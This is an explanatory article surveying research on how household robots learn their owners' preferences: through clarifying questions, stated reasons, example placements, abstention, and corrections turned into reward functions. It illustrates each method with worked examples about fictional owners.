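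In the most crowded scenarios, the planner found a free place for 96% of the objects and placed 89% according to the rule APRICOT had inferred. If that rule was wrong, the owner could still be unhappy with the result.

Preparing the rules, plans and questions took nearly ten minutes, but the robot could then pick each question almost instantly. A home robot could prepare these while its owner is on her way back from the shop.

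### Learning when to ask during a chore

Cooking breakfast involves more decisions than filling a fridge, and a robot can't prepare questions about all of them. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models ask about the right ones in a text-only simulated kitchen. It has eight breakfast tasks and 16 invented people, each with about 14 preferences, such as oat milk, or cereal before milk. Between five and six preferences apply to a typical task. A language model that knows the person's preferences answers the robot's questions.

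Untrained models tended to assume instead of asking. The researchers' training method, Reflection-DPO, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that is given the person's preferences and a student that isn't. Whenever the two would choose different actions, the software prompts the student for a question that might have helped. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, the student might ask about toppings.

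The software then measures how useful the question is:

*Δ = P(teacher's action | question) − P(teacher's action)*

Both probabilities come from the student. If Δ is large enough, the question becomes the preferred response for training. Otherwise the software may use the teacher's action, unless the student assigns it too low a probability. The last stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the student to favour these responses over what it would have done.

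The results for people who weren't part of the training were:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (reasons in words before acting) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, who knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO satisfied 6.1 percentage points more preferences than ReAct, the strongest baseline that didn't ask constantly, but it also asked seven more questions per task. With about 5.5 preferences per task, that means answering about 21 extra questions over three breakfasts to have roughly one more preference satisfied, which few owners would accept.

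The comparison is harsher than real life in one way, because the robot forgot everything between tasks. A robot that remembered Ana's oat milk wouldn't have to ask about it again. Patel and colleagues didn't penalise questions during training, but they suggest doing so. Some questions were avoidable. For example, the model that asked before every action asked whether the stove was on medium heat, which it could have checked.

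Even the teacher missed a third of the preferences, mostly because it made mistakes in long plans, such as toasting the bread but forgetting the butter. All the methods used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The simulated people also had fixed lists of preferences, so the benchmark can't show whether a question changes someone's mind. Reflection-DPO learned to ask, for example, whether the person wanted sugar, milk or vanilla syrup in their coffee. Someone who has always drunk it black may say yes to the syrup because the robot mentioned it. An open question, such as "How do you take your coffee?", is less likely to suggest an answer, but the person may forget to mention something they want.

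### Adding a reason to each choice

A robot that asks its owner to choose learns which option she prefers but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot that should fetch a box big enough for toys. Every question offers a big red box and a small blue one. The owner always picks the big box, so the robot may wrongly learn that she likes red.

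Their method, ReCouPLe, asks for a short reason, such as "the box is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction in space. A second network represents the robot's movement as another list, φ, and the software splits that list in two:

*φ = (the part along ψ) + (everything else)*

Each part contributes to the reward. Training pushes the part along ψ to explain the owner's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remaining part to give both options the same score. The robot can still use that part to learn about the task, but is less likely to link the choice to the colour.

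The researchers tested this in simulation, with cubes whose colours they swapped after training. When the robot learned two tasks together, giving it reasons raised its accuracy in predicting which cube to pick up from 60% to 82%, and its accuracy for placing a cube from 82% to 94%. Without the split, training the network to recognise the reason as well gave little benefit. With four tasks, though, the strict version did slightly worse on one of them than the system without reasons.

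Owners wouldn't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. But the training set had 1,000 choices per task, more than any owner would make, and software generated both the choices and the reasons, which were always correct. ReCouPLe is therefore closer to something a manufacturer could use with paid annotators, and nobody has shown that it works with the ten answers Ana might give.

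In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from a person rather than from software. The person compared 350 pairs of routes in an off-road driving simulator and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, and the researchers added the network's score to the ordinary task reward. The share of trips that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%.

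That comparison is with a robot that had no human feedback, so it doesn't show how much the reasons added to the choices. The task is also very different from housework. A tick list would be easy to put in an app, but it would only cover reasons the developer thought of. Tom keeps his mug out of the dishwasher because he doesn't want the paint to wash off, and that reason probably wouldn't be on the list.

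Explaining the choice in his own words, though, could save Tom several questions. If he picks the sink over the dishwasher and adds "because it's hand-painted", the robot can wash a painted bowl in the sink too. But his explanation could sound sensible and not be the real reason, so the robot should check it against his later choices.

### When to ask and when to guess

Asking doesn't always save the owner time. According to *EgoAsk*, an earlier comparison found that robots learned concepts better when they asked questions, but teaching them wasn't significantly quicker. The same study stressed that people want control over the process, so Ana should be able to tell the robot to save its questions for later.

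Limiting the number of questions is one way to protect the owner. Some of the prompts in *PACT* (2026) give a language model a daily limit on questions, along with the time, the owner's profile and what the owner has wanted before. The model should ask only if its predictions contradict each other, don't fit what it knows about the owner, or give it nothing reliable to act on.

A budget doesn't tell the robot which questions deserve to use it up. For that, it can weigh the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake, much as an owner can when deciding what to teach. If the robot's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a mistake costs *c* minutes and a question takes *t* minutes, it should ask when

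*p · c > t*

Suppose Ana takes 15 seconds to answer a question. If the robot guesses instead, it has a 40% chance of putting the crackers on the wrong shelf, and moving them takes her 30 seconds. Guessing would take up 12 seconds of her time on average, so the robot should guess. If it gets the shelf wrong, she can correct it, and it learns as much from the correction as it would have from an answer.

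By the same test, the robot should ask about Tom's painted mug. He values the mug at an hour of his time, so even a 5% chance of ruining it is an expected loss of three minutes.

The robot should also ask about choices where the owner wouldn't notice a mistake. If it wipes Ana's oak table with the wrong spray every day, she may not notice for months, so she won't correct it. When the robot decides whether to ask, it should count the harm from every wipe until she notices. A single question before the first wipe is a small bother by comparison.

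## Tidying from a few examples of where things go

An owner can't answer a question about every object that comes into her home. If Ana buys a jar of tahini, the robot should be able to work out which shelf it belongs on from where she keeps other things. She has never shown the robot where tahini goes, and neither a demonstration with mugs nor a question about fruit would tell the robot where to put it. This problem is narrower than learning a chore, because the robot can already carry a jar and only has to choose a place for it.

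### Borrowing from people with similar habits

Before language models were good enough to help, researchers filled this gap with data from other people. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) used *collaborative filtering*, the method online shops use to recommend products. It uses the choices of people who have agreed with someone before to predict what that person will choose. Because kitchens have different shelves, the researchers predicted whether a person would put two objects on the same shelf, rather than which shelf they would use.

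They collected 37,597 answers from 1,284 people about 22 kinds of groceries. An answer could be no (0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1). Each person rated at most 36 of the 179 pairs, and the software had to predict the rest. For pair *i* and person *j*, its prediction is

*r = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ*

Here *μ* is the average of all the answers, *bᵢ* is how much more popular the pair is than average, and *bⱼ* is how much more readily the person says yes than average. The last term covers personal taste. To calculate it, the software gives every pair and every person three numbers, multiplies each of the pair's numbers by the person's matching number, and adds up the results. It adjusts all these numbers until the predictions are close to the answers it has.

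The average answer was about 0.375. Suppose tea and sugar score 0.1 above that, and Ana says yes about as often as other people. Without the last term, the prediction would be 0.475, which is closest to "maybe". If her other answers resemble those of people who store things they use together, the last term might add 0.4 and change the prediction to "yes". Many people do seem to store things this way. The software gave the pair pasta and tomato sauce similar numbers to the pair pancakes and maple syrup, though it had no information about what the foods were for.

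After 12 answers from a new person, the method predicted 65% of that person's other answers correctly, compared with 50% for a method that gave everyone the average answer. A second step sorts the objects onto shelves. It can't always satisfy every prediction, because someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce.

Abdo and colleagues also asked 15 people to arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, then hid some of the objects from the software. It chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time when it had to place one object, and 41% of the time when it had to place ten using only the other seven as evidence. Fifteen other people who tried to complete strangers' partly filled shelves misplaced 7% of the objects when there were two to place and 33% when there were ten, so some of the software's mistakes were probably due to a lack of evidence rather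 than a poor method. A real robot with 15 objects already on the shelves chose the right shelf for 82% of the objects it had to put away.

Collaborative filtering has little data to use when nobody has rated an object. The researchers therefore used product categories from online shops, so that the software could treat similar products, such as salt and pepper, alike. This worked for most of the groceries, but the software couldn't make a prediction for bread or candy because the shops' categories didn't link them closely enough to anything else.

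Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, wanted to predict exact positions, such as where a fork lies beside a plate. Their neural network, NeatNet, has two parts. The first compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, the *preference vector*. The second uses this vector to predict where the person would put each object. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

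*‖predicted positions − real positions‖² + β · KL*

The *KL* term penalizes vectors that are far from a standard bell curve, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps different people's vectors comparable, so the network can use what it has learned from one person to help another with similar habits. Because the vector is short, the network has to use it for habits that affect many objects. When the researchers limited the vector to two numbers, the vectors for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate groups.

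NeatNet was trained on arrangements by 67 people and tested on arrangements by eight others. When one piece of tableware was missing from a person's table, NeatNet placed it an average of 2.6 cm from the right spot. Placing the piece at its average position in the training data instead gave an average error of 10.4 cm.

NeatNet could also place a laptop, although none of the desks in its examples had one. It compared the word "laptop" with the names of other objects using *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. The eight testers gave this placement 9.16 out of 10. A simpler method put the laptop beside the object with the most similar name, the desktop computer, which was under the desk. The testers gave that placement 1.70.

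These scores are impressive, but only eight people gave them, and everyone had arranged the same few scenes on a screen. To use either method in Ana's home, a manufacturer would first need arrangements of similar rooms from many other people.

### From placements to a written rule

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, did without other people's arrangements. A language model has already learned a great deal about household objects from text, so they used one to turn a few placements into a general rule. The system works in five steps:

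1. The owner types a few example placements, such as "yellow shirt, drawer".
2. The software writes the examples as lines of code, and the language model completes a comment that summarises them as a rule.
3. The model extracts the categories in the rule, such as "light-coloured clothing", and matches each to a place.
4. The robot drives to the nearest object on the floor and takes a close-up picture. CLIP, a network that compares images with words, picks the category that fits best.
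5. The robot picks up the object, takes it to the matching place, and repeats the last two steps until the floor is clear.

The categories make the fourth step much easier because CLIP only has to distinguish light clothes from dark ones, so nobody has to list every garment that might be on the floor. Owners can also use examples to teach the robot how to handle objects. From a few examples, the model produced the rule that the robot should place shirts but toss socks.

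In an example from Wu and colleagues, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model summarised these four placements as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. It then used this rule to place four new garments.

Now suppose the clothes are Ana's. She hangs up her dark shirts because she wears them to work, and keeps everything else in the drawer.

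| New object | Place under the model's rule | Where Ana wants it |
|---|---|---|
| White shirt | Drawer | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Drawer |
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |

The rule fits all four of Ana's examples but gets both pairs of socks wrong. Her own rule fits the examples just as well, much as three different rules fitted her kitchen shelf. A single example of black socks in the drawer would have ruled out sorting by colour alone.

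#### How accurate the rules were

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places. For each place, they gave the model two example objects and two new ones to sort.

| Method | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Language model with no examples | 45.6% |
| Place of the most similar example in a dictionary of word categories | 67.5% |
| Language model with examples but no summary | 78.5% |
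| Place of the example with the most similar name, according to CLIP | 83.7% |
| Language model with its own summary (TidyBot) | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The first row shows that common sense alone works poorly when people's preferences vary. The summary also made a large difference. Without it, the model put all the new shirts in the closet and all the new socks in the drawer, which is a sensible way to sort clothes but contradicts the example with the yellow shirt.

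When a person wrote the summary, errors fell from 8.8% to 2.5%, so most of TidyBot's mistakes came from imperfect rules. The language model was a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced. An even older version was right only 75.7% of the time, partly because it tended to list the example objects instead of finding a category for them, and a list doesn't help with a new object. Current models probably write better summaries, but they would still have to guess where Ana's socks go.

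The researchers then tested a real robot with a wheeled base and one arm in eight room set-ups, each with ten objects on the floor. Over three runs of each, it put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the right place. An overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, and CLIP chose the right category for 95.5% of those. The language model then picked the right place every time, and the robot carried out the movement successfully for 96.2%. Multiplying the three figures below 100% gives

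*0.925 × 0.955 × 0.962 ≈ 0.85*

All the losses therefore came from seeing and handling the objects. The researchers had also made the job easier by mounting cameras above the room and programming in every container's location. A robot in 2026 should need less of this help, so its mistakes are more likely to come from misunderstanding the owner.

### Testing on arrangements by real people

TidyBot's written scenarios follow fairly clear rules, but people's cupboards often don't. Ramachandruni and Chernova built a benchmark called PARSEC from 72 people's arrangements, which showed how flexible real preferences are. They hired the participants online and excluded three others who failed attention checks. Each person arranged six sets of objects on a screen. The sets mixed suitable objects with random ones, and participants placed only those they considered relevant. This produced 432 arrangements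 of 93 kinds of objects in 15 pieces of furniture.

For each test, the software sets aside one of a person's six arrangements as the answer and removes some or all of its objects. The robot's program receives the other five arrangements and any objects left in the sixth, then predicts a surface for each missing object. *Placement accuracy* is the share of predictions that match where the person put the object.

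This measure is strict. If Ana put all her mugs on the left shelf in the sixth arrangement, but the program puts them all on an identical shelf on the right, every mug counts as a mistake, even if she would be just as happy with them there. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore also counted the objects in the wrong group, whichever shelf the group was on. When the furniture started out empty or nearly empty, programs were better at grouping objects than at choosing the exact surface.

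The researchers' program, ContextSortLM, uses GPT-4 to write rules for each of the five past arrangements. It then merges these rules into one record that can list several acceptable places for the same object. Its placement accuracy was 0.59, compared with 0.53 for a version of APRICOT without the questions it normally asks the owner. Collaborative filtering and NeatNet each scored 0.28, but they had far less data about each piece of furniture than in their original tests.

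In a separate test, 108 people looked at someone's past arrangements and judged how well four programs had continued them. They accepted most differences in where objects went, but disliked an irrelevant object in a place with a clear purpose, such as the fridge's vegetable drawer. An owner might therefore accept more of the placements than the accuracy figures suggest. But the judges were guessing at a stranger's preferences, and some said they couldn't work out what the person wanted.

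### A small model for each owner

Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, asked how much of this work needs a large language model at all. Their system, APOLLO, which they presented in June 2026, trains a small model from scratch for each person and room. The model gives every object *x* and surface *s* a list of 32 numbers and calculates

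*score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s)*

Here *E(x)* is the object's list. The surface's list, *v(s)*, reflects what is already on that surface and, to a varying degree, how the rest of the room looks. The last term, *b(s)*, is higher for surfaces the owner uses a lot. The model turns the scores into probabilities and picks the most likely surface.

Five arrangements are very little training data, so the software creates more from them. It removes up to six objects from an arrangement, has the model put them back, and does this up to eight times for each arrangement. The model therefore trains on at most 40 partly filled scenes.

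APOLLO consults a language model only when the small model's top two guesses are close. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of those guesses, it does so when

*p₁ − p₂ < τ*

For PARSEC, Collin and Ayub set τ to 0.15. If the small model gives the upper shelf 48% and the lower shelf 40%, the difference is 0.08, which is below τ, so the language model decides. With 60% and 25%, the robot uses the small model's first guess. The language model decided where to put about 23% of the objects.

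| System | Average placement accuracy on PARSEC |
|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.61 |
| Small model alone | 0.59 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.59 |
| APRICOT without questions | 0.53 |
| TidyBot variant | 0.44 |

The small model did as well as ContextSortLM, and consulting the language model added only 0.02. Collin and Ayub chose τ by trying several values on predictions that both models had already made, which may have slightly inflated this gain. The stronger argument for APOLLO is that the small model runs on an ordinary processor, so most decisions need no outside service. The researchers also estimate that the whole system is about four times as fast as ContextSortLM on this benchmark.

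The small model learns an object's numbers only from Ana's own arrangements and has no other information about what the object is. If her tahini appears in none of them, training never adjusts the tahini's numbers, and the model can do little more than favour the shelves she uses most. Its top two guesses may still be far apart by chance, in which case APOLLO wouldn't consult the language model, which can recognise tahini as a food. A manufacturer could fix this by sending every unfamiliar object to the language model, even when the small model's top two guesses are far apart.

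#### Why TidyBot's two scores differ so much

TidyBot placed 91.2% of new objects correctly in its own benchmark, but its variant scored only 0.44 on PARSEC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, for several reasons:

- The variant sees one of the owner's five past arrangements, chosen at random, because TidyBot expects a single set of examples. The other programs in the table can use all five.
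- It ignores the objects that are already in the furniture.
- TidyBot's own scenarios include two examples for every place. A random arrangement may leave some shelves empty.
- PARSEC uses the choices of real people, who often accept several places for an object but get credit for only one.

The language model probably doesn't explain the drop from 91.2%, since the variant used GPT-4, which is newer than the model in the original test. The drop is therefore poor evidence about how TidyBot would do in a home if the owner gave it a good set of examples. But the PARSEC scores suggest that 91.2% is too optimistic for people whose habits don't follow a simple rule.

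### Leaving objects where they are

These tests assume that every object has a place to go. A home robot also needs to be able to decide to leave an object where it is, which is called *abstention*. Collin and Ayub made a second benchmark, APOR, which adds "unplaced" to the possible answers and covers whole rooms with three to six pieces of furniture.

APOR's users are 30 invented people with ten styles of organising. Google's language model Gemma simulated them and arranged objects in 150 rooms. One style puts nearly everything on display, while another is so selective that it leaves 72% of the objects in its tests unplaced. To balance the data, the researchers deleted 60% of the objects that Gemma had left unplaced. Nobody checked whether real people would have such preferences. The results can be used to compare methods, but not to estimate how often a robot would make the right decision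 in someone's home.

| System | Chose the right place for objects that had one | Left alone the objects it should have |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 30% | 22% |
| Small model alone | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% |

At these rates, neither model would be much use to Tom. Suppose the robot finds ten objects in his study, three of which he wants left alone. ContextSortLM would move two of the three on average and put two of the other seven in the right place. The small model would usually move only one of the three, but would also put only one of the other seven in the right place.

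A robot that never moved anything would score 100% on abstention, so the small model's 56% may partly reflect a general tendency to leave things alone. ContextSortLM tended to move objects it should have left alone, even though the researchers had given it the option of leaving objects unplaced. For this test it used Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, and a newer one might abstain more often. More complicated furniture also made it harder to decide what to leave alone. APOLLO left alone 51% of the objects it should have in the simplest third of the rooms, but only 38% in the most complicated third.

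APOLLO's small model picks whichever option is most probable, so it treats moving an object wrongly as no worse than leaving it out wrongly. Owners may disagree. If *q* is the probability that the owner wants the object left alone, *m* is the cost of moving it by mistake and *l* is the cost of leaving it out by mistake, the robot should leave it when

*q · m > (1 − q) · l*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Tom wants his newspaper left open on the table. Finding his page again would take him five minutes, and putting the paper away himself would take half a minute. On average, moving the paper would take up 1.5 minutes of Tom's time and leaving it would take up 0.35, so the robot should leave it, even though he probably wants it moved.

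The robot still needs a reasonable estimate of *q*, and past arrangements may not provide one. In APOR, an object stays unplaced because it doesn't fit the person's way of organising the room. Tom's newspaper has a place, but he hasn't finished reading it. The robot would learn where newspapers go from a hundred examples of tidy rooms, but not that he is still using this one.

### How many examples to collect

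A few examples are enough to teach a robot broad habits, such as keeping baking ingredients together or separating work clothes from the rest, but they are much less likely to reveal exceptions. Suppose Tom has 40 things in his kitchen and shows the robot where a random ten of them go. There is a 75% chance that his painted mug isn't among the ten, which is another reason to tell the robot about it directly and use examples for the other 39 things.

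None of these studies establishes how many examples a household needs, but TidyBot's two per place is a reasonable start. A kitchen with five cupboards would need ten, which would take a few minutes to type or say. The two objects for each place should differ as much as possible. A robot learns more from white socks and black socks in the same drawer than from two white pairs. Tom should also include a few things that he wants left out, because a robot that sees only objects in cupboards has no examples of things it shouldn't put away.

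After that, more examples bring smaller gains, at least if the examples are simple. Abdo and colleagues measured their predictions with an F-score, which penalises both false and missed predictions and is 1 when there are neither. The score was 0.60 after eight answers from a new person and 0.63 after 20. The eight questions had to be well chosen, because the software needed at least 12 to do as well when it picked them at random.

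The robot can collect many of its examples from cupboards that are already tidy, without any effort from the owner. But it may assume that a misplaced object belongs where it was left. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that a single stray object, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, could distort ContextSortLM's rules. The robot could show Ana the rules it has inferred from her cupboards and let her delete any that are wrong.

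Ana shouldn't trust the rules completely after a few successes. If they are wrong for one object in five, the robot still has an 11% chance of putting the next ten away correctly. For the first few weeks, it could leave unfamiliar objects on the counter beside the shelf it would choose, so that she can see its guess before it puts the tahini in a cupboard.

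## Correcting the robot during and after the work

When the robot leaves the tahini beside the wrong shelf, Ana can tell it so. A *correction* is anything an owner says or does to change what the robot is doing or has just done. It can take several forms:

- a remark, such as "not so close to the vase"
- a push on the robot's arm
- taking over, by steering the arm or finishing the chore by hand
- pressing stop
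- a score afterwards, such as a thumbs up or down

Pushing a robot's arm corrects its current movement, but the robot should also learn from the push. Otherwise its owner will have to push the arm away from the same vase tomorrow. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noted that in most research on physical corrections, the corrections had changed only the robot's current path. They proposed a single method for learning a person's reward function from every kind of correction.

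### Treating a correction as a choice

When Ana pushes the arm away from the vase, she could instead have pushed it closer or left it alone. In Jeon and colleagues' method, *reward-rational choice*, the robot learns from the fact that she picked one option over the others. It needs a set of options, *C*, and a *grounding function*, ψ, which matches each option to a robot movement. If *r* is the owner's reward function, the probability that she picks option *c* is

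*P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))*

The sum covers every option *c′* in *C*, and β is higher for people who choose more reliably. When the options are two videos, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With corrections, nobody shows the owner a list, so the robot has to assume one:

| Correction | What the owner could have done instead | Movement the robot matches to the correction |
|---|---|---|
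| Remark | Given a different instruction | Any movement that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Push | Pushed differently, or not at all | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Taking over | Let the robot carry on | The owner's own path |
| Pressing stop | Let the robot carry on | The planned path up to that moment, then standing still |
| Bad score | Given a good score | The path the owner had expected |

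Suppose the robot is carrying a plate past the vase when Ana pushes its arm away. It considers two equally likely explanations: she wants it to keep clear of the vase, or she wants the shortest path and pushed by accident. These are invented rewards for the path that follows from each option:

| What Ana wants | Push away | Do nothing | Push closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the vase | 2 | 0 | −2 |
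| Take the shortest path | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With β set to 1, the formula gives

*P(push away | keep clear) = e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.87*

*P(push away | shortest path) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.21*

Bayes' rule then raises the probability that Ana wants the robot to keep clear from 50% to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.21), or about 80%. The robot can use this estimate the next time it plans a path near the vase, even if it starts from the other side of the room.

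A robot can also interpret a remark by considering what else the person could have said. If Ana says "don't touch the vase", the robot should carry on with the plate and go around the vase. Standing still would also obey her, but if she had wanted that, she would have said "stop".

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) applies the same reasoning to remarks about how a movement should change. After a person watches one movement and comments on it, the software trains the reward function to score the change she asked for higher than the changes that other possible remarks would have produced.

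Correcting a robot with remarks can be quicker than choosing between videos. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* reports that his group's method for learning from remarks took almost half as long as comparisons, because people had to watch only one movement at a time. The topic of a remark is informative too. Someone who asks for larger slices of künefe, a syrupy dessert, but doesn't mention the syrup probably likes the syrup as it is.

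The main risk is that the robot is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. If Ana pushed the arm because she was reaching for the salt, her choice had nothing to do with the vase, and the robot has learned a preference she doesn't have. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a poor model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Their paper explains how to interpret corrections, but it illustrates them mostly on a small grid with a rug, so it's weak evidence of how well the formula describes people at home.

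#### Learning from when the owner steps in

Roboticists have often treated an intervention as a failure and given the robot the same penalty each time. Bıyık argues that this throws away information about how the person corrected the robot and what she was trying to achieve. If the robot picks up a plate and Ana grabs its arm just as it reaches the vase, it probably picked up the plate correctly and shouldn't learn to avoid picking up plates.

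His group also models what happens when the person doesn't intervene. In the vase example, someone who wanted the robot to keep clear of it would do nothing only 12% of the time, while someone who wanted the shortest path would do nothing 58% of the time. So if the robot passes the vase and Ana does nothing, the probability that she wants it to keep clear falls from 50% to 17%.

That assumes Ana was watching. If there was a 30% chance that she was, the probability falls only to 46%. A robot that ignored whether she was watching could become confident that she likes everything it does while she is at work. Bıyık describes his group's results on interventions as preliminary.

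The kind of correction may also be a clue. If Tom presses stop when he could have made a remark, he may have seen something that couldn't wait. Jeon and colleagues suggest modeling the person's choice among the kinds of correction too. The robot can combine several corrections by multiplying their probabilities, using a different β for each kind, so it could give more weight to a deliberate remark than to a hurried push.

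### Turning a remark into reward code

Reward-rational choice works best when the robot already has a list of things the owner might care about. An owner can also ask for something that isn't on the list. ROSETTA, which Srivastava and colleagues developed at Stanford, handles such requests by writing new reward code after each remark and retraining the robot in simulation. The 2025 version works in four steps:

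1. **Grounding.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, looks at pictures of the robot's last attempt and the earlier remarks, then rewrites the new remark as a clear instruction.
2. **Staging.** The same model splits the instruction into stages, so that the robot can earn points before it finishes the whole task.
3. **Coding.** A second OpenAI model, o1-mini, turns the stages into a reward function. Follow-up questions remind it about matters such as geometry, and each revision gives another version of the code.
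4. **Retraining.** Simulated robots train on up to three versions, and the person picks the video she likes best.

The first step matters because people leave so much out. One person asked the robot to start further back, then said "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o had to infer that "it" was the ball and that "no" meant the robot had the right goal but failed to reach it. It also had to keep the earlier request, so it rewrote the instruction to have the robot push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back.

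Another person complained that the robot was "way too fast". The model has to recognise this as a request about speed, which needs no new destination for the ball. The resulting code included these lines:

```
speed = norm(st[:, 7:10])
over = speed > 0.02
rew -= 0.5 * over
```

The first line calculates a speed from three numbers in the simulator's record of the scene. The second checks whether the speed is above 0.02, and the third subtracts half a point if it is. The robot then trains again with this penalty added to its other rewards.

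The model had to fill in much that the person's remark left out, including the 0.02 limit. It also made the penalty the same however far the robot exceeds that limit. If the robot can't do the task below 0.02, these lines alone would favour going as fast as possible, because the robot would then spend fewer steps over the limit. A penalty that grew with speed would be closer to what the person asked for.

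#### What the tests found

Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 remarks in five simulated settings. Two involved short tasks, such as pushing a ball onto a target, and three involved longer ones, such as stacking cubes or putting objects in a drawer. The remarks came in 35 sequences of two to four, each from a single person. People were more satisfied with the robot after 86% of their remarks, and its average success rate was 87%. The version they presented at ICLR in 2026 gives the same figures.

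The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures whether the robot met the goal in ROSETTA's own code. If ROSETTA ignored an oddly worded remark and left the old reward almost unchanged, the robot could score well without doing what the person wanted. People also often preferred less successful policies. Only 66% of their picks had the highest success rate among the options.

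In one case, a person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it there. The person chose a video of a gentle push that didn't get the ball there, because pushing mattered more to them than the exact position.

The 86% is better evidence about preferences, though only five people gave the remarks. They could also pick the best of up to three videos, whereas an owner with one robot would see only one result. Satisfaction stayed high over a conversation, at 90% after the first remark, 80% after the second and third, and 89.5% after the fourth.

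ROSETTA also worked on a real robot arm, but only with cubes. In four sequences of two remarks, the arm succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after the first remark and 80.0% after the second.

#### Where the older systems did as well

The researchers compared ROSETTA with two earlier systems that use language models to write reward code. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Eureka writes a reward function, trains a robot on it, and uses a summary of the training to improve the code. Text2Reward turns a written description of the task into reward code, which people can refine with comments. Both are designed for a goal that stays the same over several rounds of feedback.

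ROSETTA did better overall, with 33% higher satisfaction. Its advantage was largest on remarks that changed the task, such as asking for a different stacking order. However, the older systems did as well as ROSETTA or better on corrective remarks, which ask the robot to do the same task better, according to the project page by Srivastava and colleagues. A version of ROSETTA without the follow-up questions also matched the full system on corrective remarks, and the researchers suggest that the questions were a distraction in these cases.

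The comparison put the older systems at a disadvantage because they had one round to respond instead of several. It may also overstate ROSETTA's advantage in a home, where an owner whose robot has left crumbs on the counter usually wants the same job done properly. In the study, about 80% of the remarks changed the task and 25% were corrective, with some overlap, but the researchers had encouraged people to be creative and ask for changes.

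### What retraining would take at home

Ana's robot would need a simulation of her kitchen to retrain this way, including the eggs, the pan and anything else her remark was about. ROSETTA's code reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator. In the test with the real arm, software estimated the positions of the cubes from a camera image. Estimating the shape of a half-cooked omelette would be much harder.

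Training also takes a lot of practice. The researchers used 20 million simulated steps for pushing a ball and 100 million for placing one in a bin. At 20 steps a second, a single real robot would need more than 11 days for the first task and about eight weeks for the second. Running many simulations at once is much faster, but a sequence of four remarks still took two to four days, partly because people had up to a day to respond to each video.

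The owner would then have to watch the new videos, and someone would have to check that the robot still followed her earlier requests. Mistakes can also carry over from one version of the code to the next. In one of ROSETTA's failures, the code set the robot's target 10 cm above an apple. The robot still picked the apple up, but the next version of the code kept the error, and with that version the robot could no longer do it.

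Newer methods reduce some of this work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes CARD, a 2025 system that uses feedback on the robot's movements to refine reward code without retraining the robot for each revision. In *From Words to Rewards*, Urcelay and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn people's comments into labels for individual situations, then train a reward model on those labels. In tests with people, this took fewer interactions than the baseline methods. With both methods, the robot still has to train on the final reward.

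The robot may be able to act on many household remarks without retraining. With *in-context learning*, the software saves the owner's feedback and includes it in the model's input before each later chore. If Ana says "the tahini goes with the baking things", the robot can read that sentence the next time it unpacks her shopping. TidyBot gave its language model example placements in this way. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 tests, models planned placement and handling almost perfectly when given the correct preference in writing.

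In-context learning works less well for movement. In the *LIBERO-PeRM* tests, π0.5 mostly failed to follow written preferences about motion until the researchers trained it on examples. A manufacturer could do this training once for common requests, such as "slower" or "hold it by the handle", so that owners could then use those words. The robot would then need retraining only for requests it cannot yet carry out.

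### How people give feedback

These methods assume that people give feedback in the way the software is designed to interpret it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this in 2006 by asking 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, which meant mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. People couldn't tell Sophie what to do. They could only use a mouse to give her a score between −1 and 1 and, if they wanted, click on an object to show what the score was about.

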